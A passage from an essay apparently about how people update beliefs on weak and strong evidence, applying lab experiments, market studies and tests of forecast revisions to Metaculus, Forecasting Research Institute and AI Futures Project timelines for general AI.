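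In this experiment, people switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio between about 1.2 and 1.4, depending on which of the two fitted lines one uses. If people shade their guesses towards a typical signal, this threshold isn't universal, because it depends on what they think is typical. A forecaster who is used to minor headlines might overreact to a ratio of 1.1 and underreact to a ratio of 1.5.

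The same pattern appears in markets where people bet real money. Nobody knows the true strength of each day's market news, so Augenblick and colleagues used an indirect test. The test measures the uncertainty of a probability $p$ as $p(1-p)$. If people update correctly, the sum of their squared changes in probability must equal, on average, the fall in their uncertainty. For example, a forecast of 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16. A forecaster who then moves back and forth by ten percentage points sixteen times may have learned nothing, but the squared changes also add up to 0.16, which is as much movement as a well-calibrated person expects before the question is settled.

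They applied this test to more than five million bets on sporting events and about twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500 index. Prices moved too much long before an event was decided, when a day's news is usually weak evidence about the outcome. In the last two weeks before an option expired, option prices moved by the right amount or too little. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the test uses time remaining as a proxy for the strength of the news and because option prices also reflect attitudes to risk. Still, the markets overreacted when the outcome was far off, and questions about AI timelines have years left to run.

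Newer theories suggest that people who overreact to weak signals don't always underreact to strong ones. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) assumes that a signal's strength depends on several features and that people pay limited attention to each. Neglecting one feature leads people to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Neglecting several can instead make people too sensitive to the feature they do notice, so that they overreact to strong signals as well. An AI forecaster, for instance, might notice the size of a benchmark gain but neglect how predictable it was and how much it overlapped with earlier results. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction in complex environments, and a timeline with dozens of possible dates is more complex than a choice between two decks.

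### Several signals at once

The tendency to overread one weak card is compatible with Edwards's finding, because he measured how people responded to several chips together. Each of his chips had a likelihood ratio of 2.33, and the card experiment implies that people give a single signal of that strength about 92% of its proper weight. People who saw twelve chips changed their estimates by only a quarter to two fifths of the correct amount. Most of the shortfall seems to come from combining the chips, as Edwards thought, although the two experiments used different people and methods.

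The card experiment tested this directly in rounds where participants saw three cards at once, which Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) describe in an earlier working paper. Participants updated less on the three cards than on one card of the same total strength. The shortfall was about the same at every strength, so it should affect weak signals as well. But the three-card rounds always came after the one-card rounds, so participants may instead have become more cautious as the experiment went on.

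Participants could also pay to see cards before guessing. They could buy one for 50 cents, two for $1.50 or three for $3. When cards were 52.5% accurate (a likelihood ratio of 1.1), even one wasn't worth its price, but most people bought at least one. When cards were 73% accurate, the best choice was to buy all three, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity might explain why people bought the weak cards, but not why they bought too few of the strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues conclude that people overvalue seeing one weak signal and undervalue seeing several strong ones.

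Someone who follows AI could easily do the same by reacting too much to this week's model release and too little to the past year's developments. Their timeline estimate would jump around without moving far enough overall.

### Evidence that people dismiss or don't notice

In the card experiments, people had to respond to every signal, but a forecaster can ignore a development. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't apply when people ignore very weak information. So the finding that people overread a weak card when asked about it doesn't refute the claim that forecasters set small developments aside.

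People can also react to weak evidence in the wrong direction. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman called this the weak evidence effect in 2011. They gave some participants a weak reason to expect a public policy to succeed. Those participants rated success as less likely than participants given no reason did, even though people judged separately that the reason supported success. In another experiment, weak favourable evidence made people less willing to bet on an outcome of the 2010 congressional elections.

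They think this happens because people focus on the one weak cause in front of them and forget the others that could produce the same result. Someone who hears that AI will arrive soon because a model has beaten another benchmark may judge the claim by that reason alone. This mistake treats 1.1 as if it were below 1, whereas rounding down would treat it as exactly 1. Presenting thirty developments one at a time could then make a person more sceptical with each one.

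Fernbach and his colleagues tested whether people react this way because they infer that if an advocate's best argument is weak, there are no better ones. That might be a good reason, but they found that it didn't account for the effect.

The best evidence that people overlook gradual news comes from the stock market. In *Frog in the Pan* (2014), Zhi Da, Umit Gurun and Mitch Warachka compared stocks that had risen or fallen by similar amounts over the past year. Some had moved through many small daily changes in the same direction, and others through a few large jumps. If investors react fully to news when it arrives, past winners should not keep beating past losers.

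Past winners beat past losers by 5.94% over the next six months after gradual changes, but trailed them by 2.07% after sudden ones. The gains after gradual news didn't reverse later, which suggests that investors had underreacted at first and were catching up. The title refers to the story that a frog will jump out of hot water but won't notice water that heats up slowly.

This seems to conflict with the finding that option prices move too much in response to weak news. But the options were on the whole market, which investors watch constantly, while the stocks were in individual companies. People may overreact to weak news they notice and underreact to weak news they don't. Da and his colleagues found that the effect was smaller for companies with more media coverage. AI forecasters read about new models every week, so they are unlikely to miss a major release. They could more easily miss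 a steady fall in prices or a gradual rise in reliability that nobody announces.

### From participants to forecasters

The findings have very different implications for a forecaster who starts at 20% and sees thirty independent developments with a ratio of 1.1.

| What the forecaster does | Factor on the odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and multiplies all thirty correctly | 17 | 81% |
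| Overreads each one as in the card experiment, then multiplies | 83 | 95% |
| Acts as if 28% of them had never happened | 7.8 | 66% |
| Lets two developments do the work of one | 4.2 | 51% |
| Lets five developments do the work of one | 1.8 | 31% |
| Averages the thirty separate probabilities | 1.1 | 21.6% |
| Sets every one aside | 1 | 20% |

A forecaster who reads too much into each development and then combines them as poorly as Edwards's subjects did would end up between 38% and 70%, so on these figures the total update would still be too small. But that range may be too low, because Phillips and Edwards found less conservatism when each observation was weaker.

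Experience should reduce some of these errors. In the card experiment, people gave weak cards more accurate weights as they practised. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test or followed the news more closely also weighted weak cards more accurately. But people were less sensitive to differences in signal strength when strength was harder to judge, as in the basketball game. The likelihood ratio of a new AI model is very hard to judge, so expertise may not help much. Agranov and Reshidi note that errors in updating are also common among professionals and persist when the stakes are high.

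Whether people underreact or overreact to a signal may depend on the question they are answering. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) reports that people underreact when they infer a hidden state from a signal but overreact to the same signal when they predict a future outcome. Judging whether AI progress has sped up requires inferring a hidden state, while naming the year when transformative AI will arrive is a prediction. The same forecaster might therefore be too slow to accept that progress has sped up and still move their date too far when a new model comes out.

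The largest difference between these experiments and AI forecasting is that the experimenters made the signals independent. Each chip drawn from a bag counts in full, so it is a mistake to give five chips the weight of one. AI developments often overlap, so each should count for less. With thirty equally correlated signals, counting every two signals as one is right if the correlation is about 0.03, and counting every five as one is right if it is about 0.14. Correlations that small are plausible. A forecaster who updates much less than the multiplied ratios imply may therefore be making the same mistake as Edwards's subjects, or may be roughly right about how much the developments overlap.

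## Whether AI forecasters' revisions show underreaction

If AI forecasters give developments too little weight, their forecasts should keep moving in the same direction, because each revision makes up for evidence that earlier ones left out. Giving developments too much weight should lead to repeated reversals. The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 reversed more than they drifted steadily, but the record is too short to rule out either error.

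### Testing a series of revisions

By conservation of expected evidence, a coherent forecaster's revisions must average zero. So across many separate questions, a rise in someone's forecast shouldn't help an observer predict the average next change. The forecaster is probably underreacting if further rises tend to follow, and probably overreacting if falls do.

A second test uses the size of the revisions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved the rule that Augenblick and colleagues applied to betting and option prices. Write $p$ for the current probability and $q$ for the next one, and measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$. The squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty is

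$$(q-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\big] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

The forecaster already knows $p$, and the average of $q$ must equal $p$, so the right side averages zero. Uncertainty is zero once the question resolves, so the squared revisions up to that point should add up, on average, to the original $p(1-p)$.

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that two fair coins will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then moves to either 0% or 100%, so the squared revisions add up to 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

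Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% too much, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. If the argument about neglected AI developments were right, we would expect forecasts to move too little, although geopolitical questions usually resolve much sooner than questions about transformative AI.

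However, the size test is poor at detecting a steady drift. Someone who goes from 20% to 81% in thirty small steps has squared revisions that total only 0.013, while their uncertainty falls by 0.008. Those figures don't look unusual. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at catching a drift towards one answer.

Either test also has little power on a single question. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject coherent updating with 95% confidence only if the squared revisions add up to more than about 2, which would take over 200 swings of ten percentage points. There is no cutoff for too little movement, because a single series of tiny revisions can always be coherent: the forecaster may have faced a small risk of a large reversal that never came. In case B, for example, over 90% of the expected movement from the first development comes from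 the possible miss, so a run of hits produces very little movement even when the forecaster updates correctly.

Transformative AI is a single question that hasn't resolved. Greenblatt revised his forecast from 25% to 15% and then to just under 30%. The squares of those two revisions add up to about 0.03, a sixth of the total he should have expected by the time the question resolves. A coherent forecaster at 15% has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 30%, and a fall from 25% to 15% followed by a rise to 30% could have had a probability of up to 44%, so this reversal isn't a sign of a mistake. Ten round trips between 20% and 30% would be a sign of one, because a coherent forecaster would make that many with a probability below half a percent.

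Asking more AI forecasters, or asking them more questions about AI, helps less than it seems to, because a single unexpected speedup in AI progress may move a hundred forecasts the same way.

### Dates that move later when nothing happens

Many published timelines are dates, which are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that even very large swings in an expected value can be reasonable if the possible values are spread widely enough, so an observer needs to know the forecaster's uncertainty as well as the date. Median dates are even harder to test, because the median of a coherent forecast can drift in a predictable direction.

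Suppose a forecaster is sure that transformative AI will arrive within twenty years and thinks every year equally likely. Their median is ten years away. If a year passes without it, nineteen years remain and the median is nine and a half years away, so the median date has moved half a year later. If a second forecaster gives a constant 10% chance each year, their median is always about 6.6 years away, so the date moves a full year later for every year that passes without transformative AI. Neither forecaster has made an error or learned anything surprising. They could have predicted the small delay, but they also gave some probability to AI arriving that year, which would have brought the date forward by years.

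### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

Joe Carlsmith noticed that each new model makes many people more worried about AI. In 2023, he argued that anyone who expects better models should already be more worried.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% if the model fell short. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% today, they haven't accounted for evidence they already expect to get.

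Carlsmith thought he had underreacted himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that if such AI did exist, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He didn't expect to feel that confident, and soon afterwards he more than doubled his risk estimate.

Carlsmith's explanation is that people can accept a claim without it seeming real to them. A friend once told him that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. Months later he read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party. He then felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation too, although he had already been almost certain that someone would build something like it. A forecaster who shortens their timeline after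 watching a demonstration of an ability they had already predicted may be doing the same thing.

Carlsmith thinks some predictable increases in worry are reasonable. He gives the example of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%, and they expect it to rise to 10% when they pass the place where a sign would have stood if there were no waterfall. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe should similarly expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer. But the person in the boat can't justify jumping from 8% to 50% when the river looks just as they expected.

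One objection is that the later reaction may be the mistaken one. A person with a phobia of flying will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate at home. Carlsmith accepts this and says that which reaction to trust is a judgment call, though he usually trusts his later self more because it has seen more evidence. Laboratory experiments have found that people overreact to weak signals, which is some reason to trust the earlier self, at least when the new evidence is one model release.

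People may also have had good reasons to be surprised. In 2018 OpenAI claimed that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people pointed out that at this rate a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the growth would have to stop, and an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. The actual doubling time was closer to six to ten months, so growth could last longer. Someone who had believed OpenAI's figure could reasonably shorten their timeline later, even if they had known about scaling all along.

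Another difficulty is that the forecaster may never have thought carefully about the earlier probability. Carlsmith warns against keeping a new estimate low just to match a careless old one, and recommends admitting the mistake.

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, an October 2023 reply to Carlsmith, tried to follow his advice by specifying some revisions in advance. It predicted that Google's forthcoming Gemini would be about as good as GPT-4. A substantially better model would make short timelines slightly more likely, and a substantially worse one slightly less likely. A difference of more than ten percentage points across many benchmarks would count as a surprise. The reply also acknowledged that it is very hard to know beforehand how much an event should matter, and that writing down an answer might make it harder to change one's mind properly later. Still, a forecaster with such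 a record can check whether impressive news was also surprising.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Two Metaculus questions provide a long public series of forecasts. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has the easier standard. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, according to The Decoder. The table gives the crowd's median dates.

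| Forecast as of | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's median date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later. The passage of time can explain the whole change, even though it looks like growing scepticism. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. No such system had arrived by then, and removing that 36% puts the median of the rest in mid-2029, almost a year later than the crowd's actual median in July 2026.

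The same calculation would have moved the median date for general AI from July 2032 to about 2034, but the median moved only to October 2032. So forecasters seem to have treated the year's news as favouring short timelines, even though their dates moved later. The calculation is crude, though, and forecasters who never returned to update their answers would also produce a similarly small shift.

Some forecasters probably didn't return to update their predictions. In Metaculus's figures for late October 2026, forecasters together still put a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI on dates before 23 September 2026. Either many of them had left old answers in place or they thought an existing system already met the standard.

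In the three months to October 2026, the median forecasts moved almost one year earlier for weakly general AI and almost two years earlier for general AI. From August 2025 to October 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved about four months later, while the median for general AI moved about twenty months earlier. If the crowd had consistently underreacted to good news about AI, both medians should have moved earlier over that longer period.

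The Decoder reported a far larger revision in the early 2020s, when the crowd's median date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a single year. If the crowd had still been underreacting after that, the date should have kept moving earlier, but the values in the table lie between late 2030 and mid-2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Half of the experts' 80% is only about a 40% chance by 2050, so their overall median is later than that. The survey's definition of AGI is also demanding, requiring AI to outperform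 a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's earlier tournament had asked about a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, among other things, so a difference between the two surveys' results could come from the question rather than a change of mind.

Resolved forecasts are better evidence of error than revised ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only AI company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 estimates of what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026 were also too conservative.

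This supports the claim that forecasters had expected too little progress, but it doesn't show how they responded to evidence. If AI progress was faster than almost anyone had reason to expect, careful forecasters would all have erred in the same direction. They underreacted only if they saw the faster progress and still revised too little.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project became known for its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research that year. Its later forecasts moved away from 2027 and then came back.

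| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder (the project's model) | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (Daniel Kokotajlo) | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all authors) | probably in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to achieve, because it must be good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

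The move to later dates in December 2025 came with a new model. Isshiki (2026), writing for the Japanese technology site ITmedia, reported that the dates had become about four years later and attributed this to constraints such as electricity, data centre construction and chip supply. The old scenario had relied more heavily on AI improving its own software. A forecaster who adds constraints they had left out is correcting their reasoning, and this can move the date a long way without any news.

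The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving its forecasts earlier again in April 2026. Some were new developments, such as results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the project had also switched to a newer version of METR's task suite, which showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time for task lengths from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder must handle 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

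If time horizons double every four months, they take a little over six months to grow from one year to three. The lower requirement alone could therefore account for about a third of his eighteen-month revision. Because the revision was partly a response to evidence and partly a change in what he thought the milestone required, treating all of it as a delayed reaction to METR's chart would be overcounting.

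*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a much clearer reason for the November revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. They called it "very unexpected". Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

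### The swing between late 2025 and early 2026

Informed opinion reversed even faster in the winter of 2025. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. In December, he tried newer ones and called them an "alien tool" that was transforming his profession. Wiblin researched a video on why timelines were getting longer, but opinion had already reversed by the time he published it in January.

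Overreaction is a plausible explanation because Epoch AI's index rose at about the same rate throughout the period. Wiblin thinks moods about AI have swung up and down since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to the technology.

Steady progress can still produce a surprise. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent must get every one right. An agent that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish the project 13% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.5% it finishes 61% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make an agent worth delegating to. Wiblin gives roughly this explanation for the sudden success of Claude Opus 4.5. Karpathy's reversal may have been a reasonable response to agents that had started to work. If so, his mistake was to forecast a decade so confidently.

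Wiblin's own revision was more moderate. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved each of these dates about a year earlier. Someone whose timeline had followed the mood from October to December would have revised it much more.

### Three explanations for a drift

When a forecaster keeps revising in one direction, underreaction is only one possible reason. The definition, the model or the group of forecasters may have changed, or the news may have been surprising each time.

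Changes in method explain much of the movement in the AI Futures series, as in December 2025. They have also moved older forecasts. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in 2023 Tom Davidson extended Ajeya Cotra's model to include AI's contribution to its own improvement, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. A forecaster can isolate this effect by first running the old model on the new data. On Metaculus, the number of forecasters grew by less than a tenth between August 2025 and October 2026, so newcomers probably explain little of the change. Which existing forecasters returned to update matters more.

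A forecaster's revised dates alone don't show whether the forecaster underreacted or was repeatedly surprised. We also need to know what the forecaster expected beforehand. Cotra's moves to earlier dates look like underreaction if she had thought each year's progress was likely, but reasonable if she had thought it unlikely.

The November 2026 revisions have already produced this disagreement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many people seemed to be correcting an earlier failure to update. He asked what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own pace. He thought they should have made many of these updates months earlier. He also worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, though not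 far below.

Mowshowitz's criticism fits people who had believed the companies' reports but left their timelines unchanged. It fits the AI Futures forecasters less well, because they had been revising theirs throughout the year and hadn't expected a speed-up of this size. METR's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's September finding of no sustained doubling due to AI, since METR attributed only part of the speed-up to AI. But it gave outsiders a much firmer figure than they had before.

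If one of the authors had previously given a 25% chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the revision to above 50% would require a likelihood ratio of more than 3. That is as much evidence as eleven or twelve weak, independent developments with a ratio of 1.1 each, and most of it seems to have come from a single report.
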